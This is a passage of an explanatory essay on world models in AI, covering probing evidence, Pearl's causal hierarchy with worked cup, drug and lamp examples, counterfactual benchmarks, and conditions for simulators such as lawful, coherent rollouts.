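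The answer works only as well as the restrictions researchers choose. Linear probes of the same network, Othello-GPT, failed with one set of labels and succeeded with another. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

A successful probe needs a comparison with the input, which can weaken the result. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg said that it would take more work to show that the model had learned this geography, since text may already contain it in simple form. Garg checked this by predicting coordinates from the spelling of place names alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still closed 63–77% of the gap between those scores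 and 1. For places in New York City, however, the spelling predictions scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for a smaller Llama-2 model and 0.36 for a larger one. Names there often include a borough or a street number, so the probes don't show that either model has a map of the city.

The objection therefore works against probing alone. It is much weaker against the Othello result, where the probe beats a strong comparison and editing the model's internal board changes its moves as the rules require. Such evidence is harder to get for a video generator, because nobody can list the true state of a filmed kitchen in every frame. Simulated scenes would help, since a program could record how full each cup was. Researchers could then change the generator's internal record of a full cup to "empty" and check whether the video still shows a spill when the cup is pushed.

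### Does a matching structure amount to understanding?

Many people care about internal world models because they take them as a sign of understanding. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for instance, cited Othello-GPT when he wrote that language models understand the world to some extent. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) dispute this inference. They use three cases to argue that tracking states, and the rules by which states change, falls short of human understanding. They don't deny that AI systems have world models or that such systems could understand things.

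Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after falling, and the chains are laid out so that they test whether a number is prime. To test 641, somebody sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. With 641, that stretch never falls. Using a model that tracks every domino, we can explain this only by pointing out that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about the position of any domino.

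Their second case comes from mathematical proofs. Don Zagier proved in a single sentence that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = p, where p is the prime. An ingenious way of pairing the triples leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them, and because their number is odd, some triple must be its own partner. In that triple y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The last is its own partner, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

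A reader can check each step without seeing why anyone would think of those triples. Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another. A system that treats a proof as a series of states and permitted transitions can confirm that the proof is valid, but this doesn't explain why the steps come in that order.

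The third case comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. Someone can picture this clearly without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. For Popper, understanding a theory includes knowing the problem it was meant to solve.

The obvious reply is to add the missing ideas to the states. A world model of the domino computer could then track the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a framework this flexible can accommodate anything and so explains little. In their view, it accounts for understanding only by putting understanding into the states beforehand.

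That answer is too hasty for the dominoes, because researchers can name an abstract variable in advance and test for it as they would for a disc on a board. The claim would be false if a network that predicts the machine had no internal record of whether the number was prime, or if changing that record did not change the predicted dominoes. It is much harder to see how to test for the motive behind a proof or the problem behind Bohr's theory, and the critique is more convincing in those cases.

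But this critique applies to the inference from a world model to understanding, and the structural definition doesn't depend on that inference. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg advise against asking whether a network "understands" its input. The Shanghai laboratory uses the word in a more modest sense than Popper did, to mean finding the hidden state of a physical system and the causes at work in it. A video model could do that for a cup of coffee without being able to explain why people wanted a theory of how liquids spill.

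## The view that a world model must answer counterfactual questions

*World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* argues that a world model must be able to simulate counterfactuals, which it describes as reasoning about "what if" scenarios. On this view, a model with this ability will be safer and more capable in unfamiliar situations, and will have a causal understanding of the world that pattern matching can't provide.

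A "what if" question can concern either an intervention (what would a hard push do?) or a counterfactual (would yesterday's cup have stayed upright under a gentler push?). The computer scientist Judea Pearl put these two kinds of question on separate levels, both above questions about what usually goes with what. In Pearl's account, answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop can't work this out from past sales figures alone, because customers may react to the new price.

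### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the three levels using a *structural causal model*. Such a model assigns probabilities to the values of hidden background variables. Every other variable has a rule that computes its value from the background variables and from other variables. In the cup example, one rule sets how hard the person pushes and another sets whether coffee spills.

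The lowest level is association:

P(y | x)

This is the probability of outcome y among the cases in which x happened. We can compute it by running the rules for every possible background and counting the cases.

The middle level is intervention:

P(y | do(x))

The *do-operator* replaces the rule that normally sets X with the fixed value x and leaves every other rule unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to illustrate how this differs from observing that X equals x. If the dice are observed to add up to 2, both must show 1, so the difference between them is certainly 0. If somebody announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the announcement gives no evidence about the dice, and the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6.

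The top level is the counterfactual:

P(y′ would have followed x′ | x and y happened)

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps, which *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls abduction, action and prediction. They are inferring the hidden background conditions from what happened, changing the action, and running the rules again with the same background. Suppose someone pushed a cup hard yesterday, and the question is what a gentle push would have done. Answering it means working out how full the cup was and how slippery the table was, then replacing the hard push with a gentle one and predicting the result. Convincing clips of both pushes don't answer the question if the cup is full in one and half empty in the other.

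### What watching leaves out

Suppose half of a large set of opaque cups are full. People know what is in their cups, so they push full ones hard 10% of the time and empty ones hard 90% of the time. A full cup spills in 90% of hard pushes and 30% of gentle ones, and an empty cup never spills. On average, a thousand clips of these pushes would look like this.

| | Full cups | Empty cups | All cups |
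|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pushes | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Spills after a hard push | 45 | 0 | 45 (9%) |
| Gentle pushes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Spills after a gentle push | 135 | 0 | 135 (27%) |

In the clips, hard pushes look three times safer than gentle ones. But a robot that pushed all thousand cups hard would spill 450 of the 500 full ones, or 45% of the total, and if it pushed them all gently it would spill 150, or 15%. The two calculations for a hard push differ in one number:

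P(spill | hard) = P(full | hard) × 0.9 = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

P(spill | do(hard)) = P(full) × 0.9 = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

A model could predict these clips as well as anything could and still recommend the worse push.

Even a very capable model can't see through this pattern if the clips show nothing else relevant, because a different kitchen could produce the same pattern. In that kitchen, people choose how hard to push by tossing a coin, and all the cups are alike. A hard push there really does spill only 9% of the time, perhaps because it slides the cup clear of a sticky patch, and a gentle push spills 27% of the time. Clips from the two kitchens contain exactly the same mix of pushes and spills, so the model can't determine which kitchen they show.

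Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix its value. The effect of a hard push isn't identifiable from these clips, but it would be if the cups were transparent and nothing except their contents influenced both the push and the spill. A model could then find the spill rate after a hard push for full and empty cups separately, and average the two rates, weighted by the overall share of full and empty cups.

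The same thing happens in higher-stakes human decisions. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Among patients who take a certain drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% of all patients would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

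This example also raises the counterfactual question of whether the drug would have saved the patients who went untreated and died. Under the published probabilities, about 98% of them had no resistance, so the drug would have saved only about 2%. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can revive the patients and treat them. We can calculate it only because the example gives all its rules.

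### What experiments leave out

Even unlimited experiments may not settle a counterfactual if the system's rules are unknown. For example, suppose a machine has a button and a lamp, and on every round it tosses a hidden fair coin U, which comes up 0 or 1. Somebody presses the button (X = 1) or leaves it alone (X = 0) at random, and the lamp then lights (Y = 1) or stays dark (Y = 0). The machine might have either of two designs. In design A, Y = U, so the button does nothing. In design B, Y = X xor U, so pressing the button reverses the result the coin would have produced.

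| Coin | Design A, no press | Design A, press | Design B, no press | Design B, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark | dark | lit |
| 1 | lit | lit | lit | dark |

Under both designs the lamp lights half the time, whether or not anyone presses the button. Every observation and every result of intervening on the button has the same probability under A as under B. But if nobody pressed the button and the lamp stayed dark, the coin must have come up 0, and pressing the button would have left the lamp dark under design A and lit it under design B. More rounds wouldn't show which design the machine uses, because it tosses the coin afresh each time and nobody can try both actions on one toss. Inspecting the wiring could show this, but that would be a different kind of evidence.

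*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this for learned world models, and the proof bears directly on the many generators that turn random noise into an output. Training constrains only the range of outputs for each action, not which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another. So if we take a real clip, work backwards to the noise that would have produced it, and run the generator again with that noise and a different action, the result may look like a counterfactual but be wrong. A generator wired like design A fits the lamp data exactly as well as one wired like design B, yet the two give opposite counterfactuals.

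### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that cases like the cups and the lamp are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values and no feedback loops. The intervention level "collapses" into the association level for a system if every model that matches what an observer would see also matches the result of every intervention. By the theorem, such systems have measure zero, which means that they take up no more of the space of possible systems than a line takes up of a sheet of paper. The same is true of systems for which counterfactuals collapse into interventions.

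This limit also applies to larger neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that for any system of this kind, some causal model built from neural networks matches it at all three levels. But other networks match the system at the level of association and differ from it on interventions, so training on observations alone gives no reason to expect the right one. Xia and colleagues conclude that learners need assumptions about causal structure, such as a diagram of which variables affect which.

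Passive video is data from the lowest level, so the theorem applies to a model that learns from it. Good predictions alone can't guarantee correct answers about actions, however much footage the model learns from. This is a serious problem for the argument that a generator must be a world model if its predictions are good enough.

However, the theorem only rules out answering every higher-level question from lower-level data alone. Some particular answers may still be available. If people in the clips chose their pushes by coin toss, the spill rates in the clips would measure the effects of the pushes. Accidents in real footage, such as an elbow knocking a cup, also come close to interventions. The theorem also doesn't show that a network trained on video will mispredict the effects of interventions. Training might favour the true mechanism because it is simpler than the alternatives, though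 the data alone wouldn't rule those alternatives out.

Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which we can learn the effects of actions from recordings. The recorded history has to include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the result, and the recordings have to cover the actions we want to know about. A robot's recordings can meet both conditions if they include its commands and every input its controller used. Videos of people usually can't, and they also lack a record of the actions. Another model has to infer the actions from the images, so any claim about their effects depends on that model too.

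Counterfactuals need stronger assumptions, and *Counterfactual World Models* shows what a good one can achieve. Its main example is a boat pushed by a hidden current. Before the trip, a world model can only predict where the boat will end up on average over possible currents. Afterwards, the boat's actual position reveals how far the current pushed it. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, then over a short time they simply add up, and the same push applies to the other heading:

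counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

The researchers tested this rule in physics simulators, which can replay the same disturbance with a different action to show what would have happened. In four of them, ordinary predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the rule, the same trained models explained 86–96%. A related test was to find, after the event, the action that would have reached a goal. The rule succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but didn't know the outcome.

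The paper describes cases where the rule breaks. One is a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command, because its effect changes with the command instead of adding a separate force. Collisions are also difficult, because a small change in the action can determine whether two objects touch. A cup that either tips or stays upright is likely to be a hard case for the same reason. The rule also needs a world model that is right about the average effects of actions. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it can make the training data misleading about those effects, just as the careful cup-pushers do.

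### How systems do on counterfactual tests

*WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) includes the connection between alternative outcomes in its definition of a world model. In the simplest case, the model is a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose 50% of patients recover without a treatment and 70% recover with it. These two numbers go on the table's diagonal, and an experiment can measure both. The remaining number is the share of patients who would recover with or without the treatment, which no experiment can measure because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't.

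Rovai asks how often a patient who recovered after treatment would not have recovered without it. If the treatment never harms anyone, everybody who would recover without it also recovers with it. Of every 70 treated patients who recover, 50 would then have recovered anyway, so the answer is 20/70, or 0.286. If recovery with treatment is independent of recovery without it, 35 of the 70 would have recovered anyway, and the answer is 0.5. Rovai gave a Claude language model the experimental results and asked it this question five times, and it answered 0.40 every time. Rovai describes 0.40 as the answer that assumes independence, but the paper's own formula gives 0.5 under that assumption. The experimental results are consistent with any value from 0.286 to 0.714, so 0.40 is possible but no better supported than many other values.

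A larger test used 300 randomly drawn causal models. The language model's answers to the same kind of question were off by 0.23 on average, and 28% of them fell outside the range that any causal model could produce. A simple method that always assumed independence was off by 0.18. Rovai's method reports the whole range of possible values, and that range included the true value every time.

A correctly calculated range has to include the truth, so that perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The impossible answers are more informative, because the data rule them out and a system that understood the problem would avoid them. But these mistakes may be easy to fix, since Rovai finds the ranges with standard optimization and a language model that can write and run code could do the same. The test used tables of probabilities, so we can learn little from it about generators of pictures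 or video.

In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested image generators on counterfactual prompts. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects the farmer to bring food every morning until the farmer comes to kill it. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, with three prompts for each. The first prompt follows real-world laws, the second changes a law and describes the result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. If gravity pointed left, for example, the model would have to work out where a dropped object goes.

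Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and five of the researchers reviewed them and kept about a third. Two models that can read images, one of them Gemini 3 Pro, scored the pictures from 0 to 1. Here are some of the scores Gemini 3 Pro gave.

| Image model | Real-world law | Altered law, result described | Altered law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
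| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL, with a reasoning step | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

All 14 models did worse with altered laws, even when the prompt described the picture they were supposed to draw. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to draw familiar images. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring. A model that scored below 0.5 on the real-world version of a scenario automatically got zero on the altered versions, which lowers weak models' scores the most.

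In a follow-up experiment, Lei and colleagues gave ten of the models symbolic scenes that are easy to draw and asked them to apply 33 rules in real and altered forms. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with real rules and 0.52 with altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. These two models seem to have trouble applying rules even when the rules are real. Other models scored lower when the rules were altered. Janus-Pro-7B, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

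CF-World is a good test of whether a generator can depart from the patterns common in its training data. But it doesn't test counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, because its prompts describe new scenes under new laws. They include no past event whose hidden circumstances the model must infer and hold fixed.

A video game can supply that missing event, because a program can replay a scene exactly. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) built a fantasy combat game for this purpose. It can start the same fight twice with the same random seed (the number that fixes all the chance events) and change only one thing, such as whether a warrior has a shield. Any difference between the two clips is due to the shield. Ness and colleagues want such pairs because they distrust claims that a model has learned a game's rules when the only evidence is that its output looks right.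 They cite Ha and Schmidhuber's claim that their model learned "game logic" as an example.

They then used paired images from the game to train an existing image generator further. The method works backwards from each image in a pair to the noise that would have produced it, and penalizes the generator if the two noises differ. The noise is meant to serve as the shared seed. Training reduced the average difference between the noises from 0.79 to 0.09.

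However, the generated counterfactuals got worse. Their structural similarity to the images the game itself produced, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.20 with the full new method. The generator also became much worse at reproducing the images it started from, with similarity falling from 0.78 to 0.43. Ness and colleagues regard this as a loss of fine detail and show examples in which the scene stays the same while a shield appears. Judging by the scores, though, the generator may have made the two noises agree partly by discarding information about the scene. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, with single images and a small generator, but it shows that matching the hidden noise is not enough to get the counterfactual right.

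### Whether decisions need counterfactuals

Few systems would qualify if a world model had to answer counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, and much of the literature doesn't really require this. *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging video generators by "counterfactual controllability". Its formula for this contains do(actions), and the paper explains that the term means comparing possible future actions from the same starting point. This is a good requirement, as the cups example shows, but it concerns interventions, which are one level below counterfactuals in Pearl's hierarchy.

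Yu and colleagues deliberately ask for interventions. They argue that the relevant quantity for decisions is the probability of each future given the history so far and do(actions). Before acting, an agent can't know how the hidden coin will land, so it can only weigh the possibilities. Somebody who wants the lamp to light has no reason to press the button under either design, so the choice doesn't depend on which design is correct.

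Supporters of the stronger demand can reply that agents also learn from what has happened. *Counterfactual World Models* lists, among the uses of counterfactuals, finding the cause of a failure and telling a bad decision from bad luck. An agent that blames its steering for drift caused by the current will change the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues' quantity already covers part of this. The boat's drift is part of the history, so if the current is still flowing, a good interventional model will take the drift into account on the next move. The quantity does not cover judgements about the past event itself, such as who was at fault.

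In some decisions, the counterfactual itself matters. If the button is a treatment and the lit lamp is survival, then under design A the treatment does nothing, while under design B it saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone who would have lived. The survival rate is 50% under both designs, with or without the treatment. A doctor who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one has a strong reason to refuse the treatment under design B and no such reason under design A. So predicting the effects of interventions is enough when only the outcomes matter, but it may not be enough when it also matters who would have been better off otherwise.

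Some critics would go further and drop the top level. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that Dawid has questioned whether statements at that level are meaningful. The doubt is understandable in the lamp example, because no experiment with the button could show that either answer was wrong. But the designs are wired differently, and a machine's wiring gives the counterfactual a definite answer, even though the button and the lamp don't reveal it.

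### When the right answer is a range

If the data don't determine the answer to a counterfactual question, a single confident answer from a model is more precise than the data justify. A range may be better. In the lamp example the range is as wide as possible, from 0% to 100%, but often it is much narrower.

A cup that spilled yesterday after a hard push must have been full, because empty cups never spill. Of 100 full cups, a hard push would spill 90 and a gentle push would spill 30. At most, all 30 of the cups that a gentle push would spill are among the 90, which gives 30/90, or 33%. Only 10 cups would survive a hard push, so at least 20 of the 30 must be among the 90, which gives 20/90, or 22%. The chance that yesterday's cup would also have spilled after a gentle push is therefore between 22% and 33%, which is a useful answer for most purposes.

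The range can also be too wide to show whether an effect is harmful or helpful. In another of Rovai's examples, a treatment affects patients partly through an intermediate step, and the question is what direct effect it has, apart from that step. Rovai calculated everything that experiments on the treatment and the step could measure. The results were compatible with any direct effect from −0.381 to +0.187. The language model answered −0.09 each time, which hides that even the direction is unknown.

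A world model can therefore reasonably be required to get a counterfactual right only when its evidence and assumptions settle the answer. Otherwise, it should give the range of possible answers and identify what would narrow it. Even a perfect learner could not give the single correct answer to every counterfactual if its evidence left some answers open. A video generator could attempt to give such a range by producing several versions of yesterday's spill, each with different hidden circumstances that fit what happened. The versions would still have to cover the different ways those circumstances might combine with a new push, and ordinary training does not require this.

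Knowledge of how things work can narrow the range without any new data. If every cup that spills under a gentle push would also spill under a hard one, the answer for yesterday's cup is exactly one in three. Rovai found that even rules about other variables help, narrowing the range by 32% on average in one set of tests. When the laws and the full state are both known, as they can be in simple mechanics, answering the counterfactual is no harder than making a prediction, because one can start again from the same state, change the push, and calculate what follows.

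## The view that a world model must obey the laws of its domain

People who think a world model must obey the laws of its domain count even a convincing clip against a model if the clip shows something impossible. The most detailed version of this view is in *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works. The survey calls a model a *predictor* if it is reliable for only one or a few steps, and a *simulator* if its longer rollouts are good enough to compare possible actions. A third level, the *evolver*, revises itself when its predictions fail.

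That survey counts all three levels as world models, so whether a model obeys the laws of its domain determines only whether it is a simulator. Chen and Zhu (2026) are stricter in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*. They say that models that produce good pictures "remain advanced generators" if they fail automated constraint checks or fail when an agent acts on their predictions.

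### Three conditions for a simulator

A planner's question to a simulator has this form:

P(z₁, …, z_H | z₀, a₁, …, a_H, c)

Here z₀ is the model's initial internal state, a₁ to a_H are the actions over H steps, and c stands for the laws. The answer gives a probability for each possible sequence of later states. Chu and colleagues set three conditions on it.

*Long-horizon coherence* means that a rollout stays usable as it gets longer, instead of quickly degrading as errors build up. The proposed test plots performance against the number of steps. Two models might both succeed on 80% of ten-step tasks, but at fifty steps one might still succeed on 75% and the other on only 10%. Most benchmarks test only one length and would miss this difference. *WorldOracle* (2026), which compared seven robot models with recordings of real events, found that good short predictions did not consistently lead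 to good long ones.

*Intervention sensitivity* means that changing the action changes the predicted future in a stable and meaningful way. To test it, researchers run the model twice from the same start, with action sequences that differ at one step, and measure the distance between the final states. If the distance is close to zero, the model is no help in choosing between the actions. A large distance is not enough, though, because a model that sent a cup left when a hand pushed it right would also score well. Researchers therefore also need to compare the predictions with what really happens. *MiraBench* (2026) does something similar by checking whether the model shows robot actions failing when they should.

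*Constraint consistency* means that predicted futures obey the laws of the domain. The usual measure is the rate of violations, such as solid objects overlapping or energy appearing from nowhere.

Chu and colleagues don't apply the conditions strictly. They write that a model which ignores changes in the action or violates domain rules is better understood as a predictor. Yet their table of representative simulators includes Sora, which they mark as coherent but neither sensitive to interventions nor lawful, and several weather models that they mark as insensitive to interventions.

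### Three models of a falling cup

According to the survey, none of the conditions implies the others. Three hypothetical models of a hand pushing a plastic cup off a table show why.

| Model | What it predicts | Coherent | Sensitive to the push | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild bounce | A nearly correct first landing, then bounces in increasingly wrong directions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed path | A landing 20 cm from the table, whatever the push | Yes | No | Yes |
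| Ghost cup | The right response to each push, but the cup falls through the seat of a stool | Yes | Yes | No |

In the wild-bounce model, harder pushes send the cup farther and the cup loses energy with each bounce, as it should. But the cup's angle at the first landing is wrong by one degree, and each bounce multiplies the error by five. After three bounces the error is 125 degrees. The rollout still obeys the laws of physics, because a real cup that landed at that slightly different angle would have moved the same way.

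The fixed-path model also breaks no obvious law, since a hard push can lose most of its energy to friction. Its rollouts are as steady after ten seconds as after one, but nobody could use them to choose between pushes. The ghost cup keeps its shape, responds to the push and stays where it lands, so only a check for overlapping objects would reveal the problem. Each model passes two of the tests and fails the third, so passing one or two doesn't show that a model would pass the rest.

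### Why laws apply to whole rollouts

Suppose somebody drops a ball from a height of 1 m. Its landing speed is √(2gh), where g is 9.8 m/s² and h is the height:

√(2 × 9.8 × 1) ≈ 4.4 m/s

Now suppose a smooth video shows the ball rebounding to 1.2 m. To get that high, it must leave the floor at

√(2 × 9.8 × 1.2) ≈ 4.9 m/s

Nobody has touched the ball, so its energy should not have increased by a fifth. Yet each frame follows plausibly from the last. At 24 frames per second, the ball moves about 18 cm per frame just before the bounce and 20 cm just after it, a difference few viewers would notice. Every later frame is consistent with a ball thrown upwards at 4.9 m/s. The mistake becomes obvious only when someone compares the height of the drop with the height of the rebound.

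Energy can also increase gradually. A gain of 0.1% per frame is invisible, but at 24 frames per second it compounds to 27% after ten seconds. *LaWM* (2026) lists such energy drift among the faults of models whose short rollouts look reasonable.

To cover these cases, Chu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate steps by a score for the whole rollout:

P(rollout | start, actions, laws) ∝ P(step 1) × … × P(step H) × φ(rollout)

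The score φ measures how well the rollout fits the laws. In the strictest version, it is 1 for a lawful rollout and 0 for any other. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probabilities need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the ball a 50% chance of rebounding to 0.7 m, 30% for 0.9 m and 20% for 1.2 m. The strict score removes the 1.2 m rebound, which breaks the laws, and rescaling raises the other two chances to 62.5% and 37.5%.

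If a model tracks the ball's height and speed, a program can calculate the ball's energy at every step and reject any step where the energy rises. A single video frame doesn't show speed, so to check video the program has to compare several frames.

Laws also connect separate rollouts. Each of the fixed-path model's landings can be explained by a different amount of friction, even though the cup and table are the same every time. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) measures this inconsistency by using a simulator to find the physical settings that best explain each predicted future separately, and then the one setting that best explains them all. The inconsistency is the extra error from using a single setting.

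They also trained a network to predict whether several pairs of actions and outcomes could come from the same world. They used its output as an extra term in training a video model and to guide the model as it generated video. This cut the inconsistency by 84% on average in scenes with pushed cubes, pushed ropes and poured water. Using the same random noise for every future increased the inconsistency for cubes and ropes. Ness and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to improve counterfactual images by matching the noise.

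Even a model whose rollouts are lawful and agree with each other can be wrong about the particular object it is predicting. Mehta and Baviskar (2026) demonstrated this in *IMPLY* with simulated objects that slide after a puck hits them at a known speed. The distance an object slides depends on its mass and friction, so they looked for the single object that would best explain a model's predictions at five speeds. One model they constructed ignored the actual object and always predicted a typical slide. Its predictions had a disagreement score of 0.006, about the same as the 0.005 for a model with the true physics. When they added two observed pushes of the actual object to the fit, the score rose to 0.165 for the model that ignored the object, while it was 0.006 for the model with the true physics.

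V-JEPA 2-AC, a learned model, had the same problem after being adapted to the scene. Its predictions closely followed the differences between objects when it was given two earlier pushes of the correct object (correlation 0.91), but not when it was given pushes of another object (0.05). Its rollouts agreed with each other about equally well in both cases. Obeying the laws of its domain is therefore not enough to make a world model good, because many possible worlds obey them.

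### What counts as a law, and who can check it

Chu and colleagues extend the idea of a law beyond physics to four domains.

| Domain | Laws | Example of a violation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Contact, gravity, friction, conservation of energy | A cup passes through a table | Calculate, or use a physics engine |
| Digital | The rules of programs, files and interfaces | A predicted command calls a function that doesn't exist | Run the program |
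| Social | Beliefs, promises, norms and institutions | Somebody breaks a promise and nobody reacts | Ask people, or apply scoring rules based on their judgement |
| Scientific | Mechanisms that researchers have to discover | A molecule takes an impossible shape | Compare with experiments |

Checking whether a model obeys the laws of its domain is easiest in the digital domain, where the laws are a program. The survey describes a system in which a language model translates a game's written rules into Python code that lists the legal moves. A planner then searches only sequences of legal moves. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games.

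Physical laws are equally definite but can be harder to check. A physics engine needs the masses, shapes and friction of the objects, and a video shows only some of these. Anyone can see that a cup has passed through a table, but judging whether the cup slid too far requires knowing how slippery the table is. Chen and Zhu acknowledge that no single measure of physical correctness is generally accepted yet.

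Social laws are different because people break them. A model in which everybody kept every promise would be wrong about people. Chu and colleagues therefore suggest scoring rollouts low, rather than banning them, when somebody breaks a promise without explanation, renegotiation or punishment. They also report that simulated groups of language models lean towards moderation and consensus in ways that human groups don't, so too much obedience is a real risk. A social "law" of this kind is a prediction about how people usually behave, and it needs testing like any other prediction.

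### Ways to impose a law

The simplest method is a penalty in training. The model then learns to minimize

prediction error + λ × size of the violations

where λ sets how much the violations matter. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) points out that this trades accuracy against physical fidelity and doesn't guarantee that the constraints hold. Because violations remain possible, good behaviour in situations unlike the training data is some evidence that the model has learned the law. Good behaviour on familiar cases is weaker evidence.

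Another method builds the law into the model's structure. A Hamiltonian network, for example, learns a formula for a system's energy and calculates all motion from it, so energy stays constant. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) says that such networks have excellent long-term stability but can't represent friction by themselves. In such a model, a ball dropped from 1 m would bounce back to 1 m forever. Because the structure guarantees that energy is conserved, conservation is no evidence that the network has learned the law. The network does have to learn the energy formula and may get it wrong, so tests should check the formula.

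A checker outside the learned network can also enforce the law by rejecting or correcting predictions that break it. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) adds a final layer that adjusts the network's raw output to satisfy the constraints. For the bouncing ball, the smallest such correction would lower the rebound from 1.2 m to 1 m. The corrected prediction obeys the law, but it is still wrong if the real ball bounces to only 0.7 m.

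Chu and colleagues recommend hard checks while the model is running, because penalties can't rule out violations. They advise builders to "separate what is learned from what is enforced", and people who evaluate models need to do the same. If a checker throws out nine rollouts in ten, the network alone has not learned the law, although the remaining rollout may be useful and the network and checker together may deserve to be called a simulator. A tester can detect this only by counting violations before the checker removes them.

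### The medical argument

Chen and Zhu distinguish errors that only spoil a picture, such as a blurred texture, from errors about how the world changes, such as a glass that shatters before it hits anything or a tumour that shrinks without treatment. They regard medicine as the hardest test for world models because doctors can't learn by trial and error on a patient, their observations are sparse and biased, and the wrong treatment may do permanent harm.

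A simulator could compare treatments in advance. Chen and Zhu describe the Medical World Model, in which one part proposes treatments, another simulates how the tumour responds, and a third evaluates the results by predicted survival. But nobody sees what the untried treatments would have done, so errors about them may never be discovered. Constraints are one of the few ways to check these predictions. The proposed "laws" include survivable ranges of blood pressure and oxygen, rules for how drugs move through and affect the body, and expectations about how a disease progresses.

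This is a good argument for checking medical rollouts, but many of these laws can't be strict. A drug can't act before the patient has taken it, and a model should never predict otherwise. But tumours occasionally shrink without treatment, so a model that ruled this out would be wrong. A model that always kept blood pressure within the survivable range could never predict that a treatment would kill the patient. Rules about tumour growth and blood pressure work better as probabilities or warnings.

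A prediction can pass every physiological check and still be harmful. Chen and Zhu warn that a model trained on biased records might predict worse outcomes for underrepresented groups because of past inequities in care rather than physiology.

### Unknown, invented and approximate laws

In much of science, nobody knows all the laws. A checker can enforce only the known ones, such as conservation of mass in a chemical reaction whose mechanism is unknown. Some laws also change. Chu and colleagues give the example of viruses, where the traits that help a variant spread are different at different times. A checker that enforced an outdated pattern might reject a correct forecast. A model in such a domain has to revise its laws as well as obey them, which is the role of the evolver.

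Invented worlds are less of a problem for this view, because it asks a model to obey the laws of its own domain. In *Minecraft*, a tree stays up after a player removes the bottom of its trunk, and a model of the game should show that. Changing laws on request is harder for a single model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes PhyWorldBench, a benchmark with prompts that deliberately violate physics, which test whether a video model can follow them and still keep the scene logically consistent. A generator with Earth's gravity built into its structure would fail some of these prompts, even if it modelled real scenes well.

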